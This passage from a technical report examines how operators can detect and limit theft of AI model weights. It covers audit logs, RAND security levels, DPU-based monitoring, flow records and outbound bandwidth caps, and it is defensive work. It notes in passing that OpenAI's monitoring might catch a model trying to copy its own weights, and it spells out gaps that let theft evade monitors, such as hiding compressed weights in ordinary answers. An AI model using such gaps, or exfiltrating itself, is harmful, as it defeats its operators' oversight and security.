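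| Unfamiliar destination | 0.3 | Outgoing transfers with addresses and sizes | Transfer to another node or a familiar cloud service |

If the theft met all four conditions, about three in four alarms requiring them would be real. But the intruder in the three-day case used the server's own account and would not have set off this alarm. Dropping the account condition would leave about three false alarms a year and would catch the intruder in that case if they had run a copying program. An operator does better to keep the conditions that an intruder would find hard to avoid than to add as many as possible. Real cases are also less tidy than the table because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, an engineer testing a new program is likely to do it at an odd hour and send the results somewhere new.

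A detector with a fixed false-alarm rate also accumulates false alarms for as long as it runs. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this for detectors that check an inference server's answers. Its method combines weak evidence across many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.

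An operator could apply the same principle to reads of the weights. The detector gives each server a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by some factor after every read, and raises an alarm if it reaches 1,000. If the factors average 1 or less while nothing is wrong, the chance of a false alarm on a given server is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the detector runs. Suppose that 1 percent of legitimate reads and 20 percent of an intruder's reads have some odd feature. An odd read then multiplies the score by 20 (20 / 1) and an ordinary read by about 0.81 (80 / 99). Starting from a score of 1, three odd reads in a row bring it to 8,000 and set off the alarm. Across 1,000 servers, the company should expect no more than one false alarm in total, instead of 1,460 a year.

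The method is better at catching an intruder who reads the weights repeatedly over time than one who copies the checkpoint once, because a single odd read scores only 20 and raises no alarm. The guarantee also depends on the 1 percent figure staying correct, and a software update that changed how every server loads the model could suddenly make it wrong. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the trusted traffic used to calibrate their detector resembles the traffic it later checks.

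### Monitoring at RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* contains the best-known list of what a company should record about its weights. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and described five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. RAND presents the levels, which are cumulative, as benchmarks for judging a company's security, not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about the lower two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones.

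| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit that holds them, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Records of all sensitive interactions in a system that allows writing but not editing; control of copies, or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Manual review of samples; automatic detection of anomalies; frequent checks for intruders and altered software; decoy weights |
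| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Logs that hardware protects from editing; an alert for any communication outside known patterns; a delay for reviewing changes to the code that handles weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new monitoring measure |

A company could meet the SL1 requirement with the storage log that misled the investigator earlier, because RAND accepts a record of access to the storage unit. A company that leaves its cloud storage on default settings would not meet even this requirement. SL2 is the lowest level that would clearly help in the three-day case. Its requirements treat both direct access to the weights and any code that can access them as sensitive interactions, and they apply to every copy, which would include the one on the node's local disk.

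RAND's listed anomalies at SL3 include sudden increases in throughput, unusually long connections and large outputs that are not readable text. A terabyte leaving an inference node should qualify. SL3 also includes comparisons between the software in use and a trusted reference copy. These can reveal an intruder's changes, but as SecurityWeek notes in an article on RAND's framework, a thief can leave the original weights untouched.

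At SL4, staff list every legitimate kind of communication and anything else raises an alert, whereas the 0.1 percent detector looks for suspicious events. Staff either add the new behaviour to the list or treat it as a breach. This is practical only where a system does a few things repeatedly, which is true of many inference nodes but few research clusters. RAND concedes that an organisation may be unable to apply the approach to all its resources.

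Decoy weights could reduce false alarms, though RAND reports that many experts consider them ineffective. RAND's example is a fake copy on a poorly protected server that no employee can use, so anyone who opens it is almost certainly an intruder. Backup programs and security scanners could still set it off unless staff exclude them. In the three-day case, the intruder was already on a node that held the real weights and had no need to look elsewhere, so an untouched decoy would not show whether the real weights had been read.

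SL5 keeps the monitoring of the lower levels and adds isolation, such as storing weights on a network with no outside connection and never letting anyone work on the system alone. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable with existing products.

RAND's later work has not revised these monitoring requirements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and describes its new levels as building on them. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, lists access restrictions, secure storage and encryption for the weights of deployed models, but no log of who reads them. A company that followed only that list could protect its weights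 reasonably well and still be unable to investigate a theft.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft, written outside RAND, of requirements for the highest security level. It has no section on audit logging. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and states that a company also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so the missing section does not mean that the drafters consider logging unnecessary.

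### Copies that nobody monitors

Even an excellent log covers only the copies of the weights that someone knew to include. RAND lists additional copies of sensitive data as a separate way to steal weights, because an organization may monitor and secure them less thoroughly than the main copy. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's local copy. Others are left over by accident, such as training checkpoints or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete, and the organization may not know they exist. RAND's examples from other fields include Uber, where attackers found backups of user data in a less secure environment.

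A training run that saves a checkpoint of the weights every six hours for 90 days writes 360 checkpoints, and those from the last few days may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A script normally deletes the old ones. If it fails for a week, 28 checkpoints may remain in a directory that no audit rule covers, and reads of those files would not appear in the log for the release directory.

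Copies of the weights may also exist outside the cluster. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to decline. Her personal estimate was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much lower. SL2 already requires companies to store weights only on servers.

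An investigator therefore needs an inventory of copies before reading any logs. Searching for files with the same cryptographic hash as the checkpoint finds exact duplicates but misses a 4-bit version, a copy in another file format or one split into different pieces. Searching for very large files finds more of these but also returns many datasets. Neither search finds a copy deleted before the investigation began, although a record of file creation might show that it existed. In the three-day case, the investigator should also check which other weights the server's account could read, because the intruder may have preferred a newer, unreleased model in a shared directory.

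### Retention, clocks and protected storage

RAND's list of measures sets no minimum time for keeping logs. SL3 refers companies to a NIST standard, SP 800-171, which requires them to keep audit records for as long as investigations need them but does not specify a number of days. In the three-day case, the engineer noticed the program quickly. The ShadowRay intruders had almost seven months, and RAND writes that most advanced groups remain undetected for years. A site that deletes its logs after 90 days would have no record of how such an intrusion began.

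Keeping records of file opens for a long time takes little storage if they cover only the weights. If the 1,000 servers in the earlier example each open 200 checkpoint files four times a day, they produce 800,000 records. At about a kilobyte each, these take up 0.8 gigabytes a day, or 290 gigabytes a year, which is not much more than a single 4-bit copy of the model. File and network records also need to be kept for similar periods. If a company keeps file records for a year but network records for only 30 days, an investigator who arrives in the third month after a compromise can show that a program opened the weights, but not whether they were sent out of the network.

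Matching records from different machines requires their clocks to agree. Suppose the scheduler, using a node's clock, recorded that an engineer's job ended there at 03:12:00 and another user's job began ten seconds later. The cloud storage log shows a download of the checkpoint at 03:12:40 under the role that all jobs on the node share, so the second user appears to be responsible. But if the node's clock was a minute slow, the engineer's job really ended at 03:13:00, and the download took place during that job.

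Two clocks that are each accurate to within one second can still put events less than two seconds apart in the wrong order. Machines normally correct their clocks against a common time server, and SP 800-171 requires this capability. Logging the size of each correction lets an investigator check it months later. An intruder with root can change a node's clock, so the central log service should add the arrival time from its own clock to each record.

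Logs also need protection from anyone who could benefit from changing them. Under RAND's SL2, log storage should accept new records but not allow edits. For SL4, RAND suggests a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that nodes can send records to a separate network but nothing can reach back to alter them. A company that cannot do this can at least give control of the log store to people who do not administer the cluster. Otherwise, an intruder with a cluster administrator's password could also delete the evidence. If each node numbers its batches of records, the log service can detect missing batches.

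### What "no evidence of access" means

After an intrusion, a company may announce that it has found "no evidence" that anyone accessed its weights. That finding is informative only if the search would probably have found something after a real theft. In the three-day case with default records, the finding is true but uninformative, because those records could not contain such evidence. It is also true in the version with fuller records, where only the inference server opened the files, and there it is far more informative.

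Finding no sign of theft in the logs is stronger evidence when the logs were more likely to record one. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the intruder copied the weights. If the logs would show a theft half the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 33 percent. If they would show it 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 9 percent, and at 99 percent it falls to 1 percent. If the logs could never show a theft, the probability stays at 50 percent, however carefully the investigator searched. "Evidence of no access" is a fair description only when the logs would very likely have shown a theft.

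Even then, the phrase is truthful only if it comes with a statement of which records exist and what period they cover. In the three-day case, the fuller records are good evidence that the intruder's program did not open the files on disk, but weaker evidence that it did not read the weights from memory.

| Evidence in the three-day case | What the company can truthfully disclose |
|---|---|
| Default records, no traffic totals | An intruder ran a program for at least three days on a server that held the weights and could have copied them. No records exist that would show whether this happened. |
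| A storage log with no downloads during the intrusion | The same, and the intruder did not download the weights from central storage in that period. The log does not cover the copy on the server. |
| Full records, no suspicious file opens, little outgoing traffic | Records for the whole period show that the intruder's program did not open the weight files, and that at most 0.04 percent of the weights went to an unfamiliar address. They do not cover reads from memory. |
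| Full records, all files opened, 1 terabyte sent out | The intruder copied the weights. |

The storage log is the easiest to misuse, because a statement like "Our storage logs show no downloads of the model during the incident" would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the weights were safe. Hugging Face could go further than most victims in its July 2026 disclosure because it had a detailed log.

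RAND's SL2 calls for companies to report severe breaches, including suspected ones, to law enforcement and others concerned, so a company that suspects a theft is expected to report it even if its records cannot confirm it. Because a company cannot withdraw a stolen copy of its weights, it is prudent for one with only default records to plan as though the intruder has the model.

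## Monitoring from outside the node's operating system

A full endpoint agent on every GPU node would supply most of the records missing under default settings, but many operators will not install one, and an intruder with root could stop it from reporting. Operators can instead record activity on the node's network card, in the storage system or in the network, outside the control of the node's operating system. They can also limit how much data leaves the cluster, or run a much smaller collector on the host that sends its records off the node immediately.

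### Reading a node's memory from its network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It can read the host server's main memory without running any program on the host, so security software on the card can look for intruders there.

Monitoring from outside the operating system predates GPU clusters. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) describes Copilot, a monitor that read a host's kernel memory from a card and displayed it on a second machine. Unlike the host's own tools, a card does not rely on information from a kernel that a rootkit may control.

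NVIDIA's DOCA Argus monitors the host from the company's BlueField DPUs. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel version and picks a matching map of where that kernel keeps its data. It copies selected regions of memory and decodes them into processes, open files and network connections. A policy engine drops activity that matches no rule and reports the rest as events, which describe what the node is doing, or alerts, which call for investigation. Argus scans again after a delay that the operator sets.

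The kernel has to keep some record of every process it runs, so Argus may find a process that the host's own tools no longer list. Its alert for hidden processes could have helped in the REF3364 mining case, where a rootkit hid the intruder's processes from other programs. Argus also reports GPU utilisation, but NVIDIA has not yet documented the fields in those messages, so it is unclear whether they would have contradicted the falsified reading of 0 percent.

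### What Argus could record about a checkpoint

In the version of the three-day case where the intruder copied the weights, the copying program spent 50 seconds on each of 200 files, so Argus would have had time to observe every one. It could report the program's start, command line and parent process, then each file's path, its size and whether the program opened it for reading or writing. It also reports TCP connections, the ordinary kind used on the internet, with the number of bytes sent. An investigator could match the 200 files to a connection that sent 1 terabyte and reach the same conclusion as with an endpoint agent and audit rules.

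Like an audit file watch, these records would not show how much of each file the program read. Linux tracks the current position in every open file, which would show how far an ordinary copying program had read, but NVIDIA's list of fields does not include it.

Periodic scanning can miss brief activity. If Argus scanned once a second, a file open for a tenth of a second would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a scan. Large files are easier to catch because they take longer to read. A 5-gigabyte checkpoint file takes 2.5 seconds even at 2 gigabytes per second. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* notes that a card cannot lock the kernel's data while reading it, so the kernel may change a record halfway through the copy.

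Argus's settings matter as much as those of endpoint agents. Argus doesn't send its records to a central service until an operator supplies an address, and its periodic report of bytes per connection is off by default. Its alert for connections that exceed a data threshold would be well suited to detecting weight theft, but NVIDIA rates it as low severity and rates clearing the shell's command history as high. A site concerned about weights would want to reverse that order in its central log service. Argus also has configurable limits on the processes and open files it tracks, and it reports when it reaches one, so staff know the record may be incomplete.

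Some thefts would leave no distinctive event, because malicious code running inside the inference server can read weights already in memory without starting a new program or opening a file. The documented events cover TCP connections but not RDMA. Argus can raise an alert when a container loads a program library that was not in its original image, but a malicious package written purely in Python may load no such library. It can also report when a process creates new executable memory, a possible sign of injected code, but many machine-learning frameworks do this legitimately when they compile code as they run.

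NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* for version 3.2.0, an older edition, states that Argus extracts information only from kernel structures. This limit matters to customers who don't want a provider reading their data. The current edition refers more broadly to selected structures in host memory and lists shell commands among the events. Bash keeps its command history in its own memory rather than the kernel's, so the limit probably no longer fully applies. Neither edition suggests that Argus inspects model weights.

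### Vendors' claims about overhead and tampering

NVIDIA claims that Argus monitors a node without affecting AI performance, and that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the security policies that BlueField enforces. Trend Micro, which sells an endpoint detection product built on Argus, calls the design "zero-overhead" and "invisible to attackers". Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Factory* (2026) describes sending Argus events to the company's central security platform, and also claims that this does not reduce performance. None of these companies supports its claim with measurements from a stated workload, and no independent test of Argus appears to have been published.

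Very low overhead is plausible. If the card read 100 megabytes of kernel data per second from a server whose memory can deliver 500 gigabytes per second, the scan would use 0.02 percent of that capacity. It also would not use the host's processor cores, so it should not cause the kind of interruption that slowed ASCI Q. But "zero" is a marketing figure, and an operator could check it by timing a fixed workload many times with Argus on and off.

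NVIDIA (2026) also advertises threat detection "up to 1,000x faster" than existing agentless products, which it does not name. This comparison does not show how Argus would perform against an ordinary endpoint agent running on the host.

The claim that Argus resists tampering is stronger for the monitor itself than for the evidence it reads. Root on the host gives an intruder no direct control over software on the card, so Argus can keep running, and events it has already sent remain safe. But an intruder who controls the kernel also controls the memory that Argus reads, and could use it to make a working monitor report false information. Argus is harder to deceive than an agent because it doesn't rely on the kernel's normal answers, but nobody outside the vendors seems to have measured how much harder.

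NVIDIA requires its Argus container to run on the card in a privileged mode that can read the whole system's memory, and the host needs a setting that relaxes the usual limits on what devices may read. Anyone who took over the card could read the same memory, including any model weights in it, so the card needs monitoring and patching too.

The main cost of Argus is hardware, since each node needs a BlueField-3 or newer card. NVIDIA has tested Argus with only one family of virtualisation software, KVM. NVIDIA says it builds BlueField-4 processors into every compute node of its Vera Rubin platform, so coverage should spread as operators buy new machines. Argus cannot monitor existing nodes with other cards. On rented servers, the provider usually controls the card.

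### Logging and access control on the storage side

Storage systems can log file reads in a place where a job on a compute node cannot erase the records. These logs are usually off by default, and they miss reads of copies stored on a node. A newer approach also controls who may open a file.

On 31 May 2026, NVIDIA announced DOCA Vault, which controls file access from the DPU. Vault checks whether a workload may open a given file and can refuse before any data reaches the host. NVIDIA expects partners' storage platforms with this technology to be available in the second half of the year.

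NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide* describes a design in which the card mounts the network file system and exposes only a virtual device to the host, which sends its file requests through that device to the card. This moves the file system off the host, along with the permission checks that a compute node's kernel normally makes. Root on the host would no longer be enough to read everything in shared storage, provided the node has no other route to the storage servers.

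TrendAI's *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA* describes an example in which one customer's container on a shared cluster tries to open another customer's model. Argus reports the process, user, container and path. Vault checks the request against a policy on ownership and permitted paths, blocks it and stores the decision in an audit trail outside the host. TrendAI also describes raising a single alarm when a file open is followed by a connection to an unknown address. That combination separated theft from ordinary loading in the earlier false-alarm example. TrendAI sells the product, and its account includes no test results.

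The card still depends on the host to identify the process behind a request, so a compromised kernel might attribute the request to an approved program. Rules about nodes are more dependable than rules about programs because even a compromised kernel could not open files that the policy denies to the whole node. An approved training job that contains a malicious package would satisfy both kinds of rule.

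Vault covers less than some of its partners' announcements imply. Lockwood points out in *Vera BlueField-4 STX* that the storage company MinIO promised to use Vault for S3, the common protocol for object storage, although Vault handles only files because it depends on the virtual device. Lockwood discloses that he helped create another storage company's design for the same platform. If he is right, Vault would not cover a checkpoint that a node fetches from a cloud bucket. It also would not cover the copy on the local disk in the three-day case, since it controls remote storage.

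### Network flow records

A flow record summarises a connection by listing the two addresses, the ports, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. Switches, routers, firewalls and cloud networks can produce them. The records leave out the content, so encryption doesn't affect them.

Flow records close part of the kernel-bypass gap because RDMA packets cross the network even though they bypass the host's operating system. When RDMA runs over Ethernet, a switch can count the bytes one node sends to another even if neither host records the transfer. On InfiniBand, an operator may have only totals for each port. Either kind of data would help detect cases where one node opens the checkpoint and another sends it out, although the copy could be hard to distinguish from a busy training job's normal traffic.

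Many switches sample packets to reduce the work of monitoring. A terabyte sent in 1,500-byte packets is about 667 million packets. A switch that records 1 in 10,000 would capture about 67,000 of them, enough to estimate the total to within about 1 percent. A reverse shell that exchanged only 5,000 packets would have about a 39 percent chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling can therefore measure a large theft but will often miss the intruder's control connection.

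If nodes reach the internet through a shared proxy, the device at the edge of the cluster records the proxy as the source, so an investigator needs the proxy's log to find the node. Flow records also don't identify the user or program responsible for the traffic.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A cap on outbound traffic makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. The cap works even if the intruder controls every node, as long as they don't control the device that enforces it.

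A transfer takes 8S / R seconds, where S is the size in bytes and R is the rate in bits per second. The table gives transfer times for a one-terabyte checkpoint and for copies compressed by factors of 16 and 100.

| Outbound rate | 1 TB | 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 10 GB (100 times smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
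| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1 hour 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |

A bandwidth cap gives people more time to notice an intruder before a copy finishes. In the case where the engineer found the intruder after 72 hours, a limit of about 31 megabits per second would have kept a full-size copy from finishing by then. The limit would have to fall to 1.9 megabits per second for a copy compressed by a factor of 16, and to 0.3 for one compressed by a factor of 100.

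The cap also lets an investigator calculate the most data that could have left, even if the node kept no records. At 1 megabit per second, that is 32.4 gigabytes in three days. The company still could not conclude that the weights were safe, because 32.4 gigabytes is enough for three copies of the most heavily compressed version.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence for these compression ratios. They reasoned that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can spend a long time restoring a model. Their method groups similar weights, stores a short code for each group, and then trains the restored model further to recover its performance. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and lost 1.6 percent of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They call this 16-fold compression,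 although 1.15 bits is about a fourteenth of the usual 16.

The case for much higher ratios is weaker. The 100-fold figure depends on larger models. When a 70-billion-weight model was compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, the restored weights stayed close to the originals, but this does not establish how well the restored model works. A 7-billion-weight model at 1.52 bits per weight scored only 48.5 percent on MMLU, where guessing earns 25 percent, although it had much less retraining than the smaller model. A defender should still plan for more than the tenfold margin that RAND suggested in 2024.

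A cap on outbound traffic is harder to set for inference servers because they have to send answers to customers. Suppose a company sends customers 1 terabyte of text a day, about the size of the model's weights. That averages 93 megabits per second, and the company sets the cap at 300 to leave room for busy hours. An intruder using only the spare capacity could send out a full-size copy of the weights in about 11 hours. A graph of total traffic would show the increase, but someone would have to check it that day.

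A patient intruder could instead hide the weights in ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take by dividing the compressed size by the amount of hidden data sent each day. With a fixed chance p of detection per day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Suppose 1 percent of the company's text, or 10 gigabytes a day, carries hidden weights and p is 10 percent. A full-size copy takes 100 days and succeeds 0.003 percent of the time. A copy compressed 16-fold takes 6.25 days and succeeds 52 percent of the time, and one compressed 100-fold takes one day and succeeds 90 percent of the time.

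Assuming a fresh 10 percent chance of detection every day is generous to the defender. A detector that cannot recognise hidden data on the first day may not recognise it on the hundredth, in which case a longer theft would be little more likely to be caught. Slow copying can also get past caps that limit the transfer rate but not the total. Over seven months, roughly the length of the first ShadowRay campaign, an intruder could send a terabyte at an average of 0.44 megabits per second. A cap therefore needs months of traffic totals for each destination.

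Some proposals reduce legitimate traffic so that the cap can be tighter. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if detection fails. They note that the cap works only when the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and suggest moving data-heavy systems inside the protected area or processing outputs there before transfer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* uses the fact that text compresses much better than weights usually do. It proposes that the most capable models send only short answers to a weaker model outside, which writes the full text.

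*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. In the three-day case, a direct connection from the copying program to an unfamiliar address would break that rule at once. An intruder with customer accounts could still request answers that contain hidden data, so the paper combines the rule with customer identity checks and monitoring of the answers.

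### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about their clusters

Anthropic has published the clearest commitment to bandwidth limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult, but it published no rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as an example of egress limiting with strong guarantees, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

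Anthropic reported that setting the limits also improved detection, because it forced staff to work out how data flows out of internal systems. An employee who needs access to the weights must also authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires after a limited time. An investigator could compare the record of these approvals with the storage log and look for employee reads that nobody approved.

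The same document lists central logging of security events, automated alerts, network intrusion detection and monitoring of access to weights. It describes endpoint detection and a list of approved programs as protection for company devices in discussing employees' computers, so it is unclear whether GPU nodes use either. Anthropic also listed reducing exceptions to its controls as future work, so some exceptions existed in May 2025. It designed these measures to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and excluded state attackers who target the company specifically.

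OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 in response to its models' growing skill at hacking. The company promised restricted network access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring and detection for its most capable models, but gave no bandwidth limit. As part of the monitoring, staff and automated systems review the models' reasoning and actions for risky behaviour. These records might expose a model that tried to copy its own weights, but not a human intruder who ran a copying program on the same node.

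According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. Two weeks is 3.8 percent of a year, slightly more than the 3.2 percent slowdown in the earlier example of badly timed agents on 1,000 nodes. The comparison is rough because the pause covered only some training runs and the work went beyond host monitoring. Still, an operator that rejects monitoring to avoid a small continuous slowdown may lose more training time after an incident.

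Google DeepMind has published recommendations rather than a description of its clusters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for monitoring, logging and exfiltration detection from the first stage of training through customer use, and for finding weights stored in the wrong places. It also recommends that other software reach a model only through a narrow interface. According to the paper, an attacker could gradually recover some information about a model's weights by sending it many requests, which might require limits on each customer's use.

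These documents show what the companies consider important and, in Anthropic's case, what it had started to do. None gives enough detail for an outsider to work out how long a theft would take or whether opening a file on a GPU node would be logged.

### Smaller measures on the host

An operator without BlueField cards can still get much of the missing record from a narrow collector, such as a few eBPF programs or audit rules that log program starts, outgoing connections, file opens in checkpoint directories, and kernel module loads. The measurements described earlier suggest that this should add very little overhead to a GPU training job. In the three-day case, the copying job would have generated about 200 file records and a handful of others, a few hundred kilobytes in all. A narrow collector does not block anything, and somebody has to maintain its rules and write the alerts that a commercial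 agent would include. It also becomes unreliable once an intruder has root.

Read-only images make unusual activity easier to recognise. The node starts from a fixed copy of its operating system and software, which programs cannot change while it runs, and containers can work the same way. According to NVIDIA's Argus guide, containers started from the same immutable image should behave alike, so a program that was not in the image deserves attention. The operator has to give Argus a list of hashes of approved programs and libraries to compare against. Collecting these hashes is easy for an inference server that changes once a month, but much harder for researchers who install new packages every day.

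A read-only image does not record reads of the weights, and it only partly restricts an intruder. Nodes need some writable space for temporary files and checkpoints, and an intruder may be able to run programs from there. The standard tools in the image can also copy files. Restarting from a clean image removes many kinds of persistent change but also erases local logs, so an operator who uses read-only images has to send logs elsewhere.

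Forwarding log records immediately protects the ones that show how an intruder got in. If a node sends its log in five-minute batches and an intruder gains root after four minutes, the intruder may be able to delete the record of their arrival. If the node sends each record within a second, the intruder would have to gain root almost at once to do this.

Forwarding logs across the boundary uses part of any bandwidth cap there. If 1,000 nodes each send 2,000 one-kilobyte records a day, they send 2 gigabytes in total, an average of 0.19 megabits per second. That is small for a network but almost a fifth of a 1-megabit-per-second cap. The log channel is also another route by which data can leave. Keeping the main log store inside the boundary, in the management zone where NIST's guide places it, avoids both problems, and the store can then send only alerts and summaries outside.

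### Gaps that each measure closes and leaves open

| Measure | Gaps it closes | Gaps it leaves open | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory inspection from a DPU (Argus) | No agent on the host; a recorder that host root can switch off | Bytes read, RDMA, code inside an approved process, false data in the kernel | A BlueField-3 or newer card in each node | Product manuals and vendors' claims |
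| File control from a DPU (Vault) | Unapproved access to shared files; reliance on the node's kernel to enforce permissions | Local copies, object storage, weights in memory | New storage platform | Vendors' descriptions and one outside comment |
| Storage read logs | No record of who fetched a checkpoint | Later use of copies, shared credentials | Log volume, sometimes a separate file system | Providers' manuals |
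| Network flow records | Size and destination of transfers that bypass the kernel | Content, user, data hidden in normal traffic | Log volume and some sampling error | Common practice and arithmetic |
| Outbound bandwidth cap | Unlimited loss before anyone notices | Compressed or slow theft; who read the weights | Redesign of data flows | Arithmetic, tests on small models, one laboratory's early use |
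| Narrow eBPF or audit collection | Program starts, connections and checkpoint opens | Reads from memory, intruders with root | Staff time | Measurements, mostly on machines without GPUs |
| Read-only images | Many changes that survive a restart; unfamiliar system programs | Reads of weights, software that users install | Less freedom for researchers | Product manuals and general reasoning |
| Immediate log forwarding | Records lost in a reboot or deleted later | Events that nothing recorded, false records after root | Network capacity and a protected log store | NIST guidance and incident experience |
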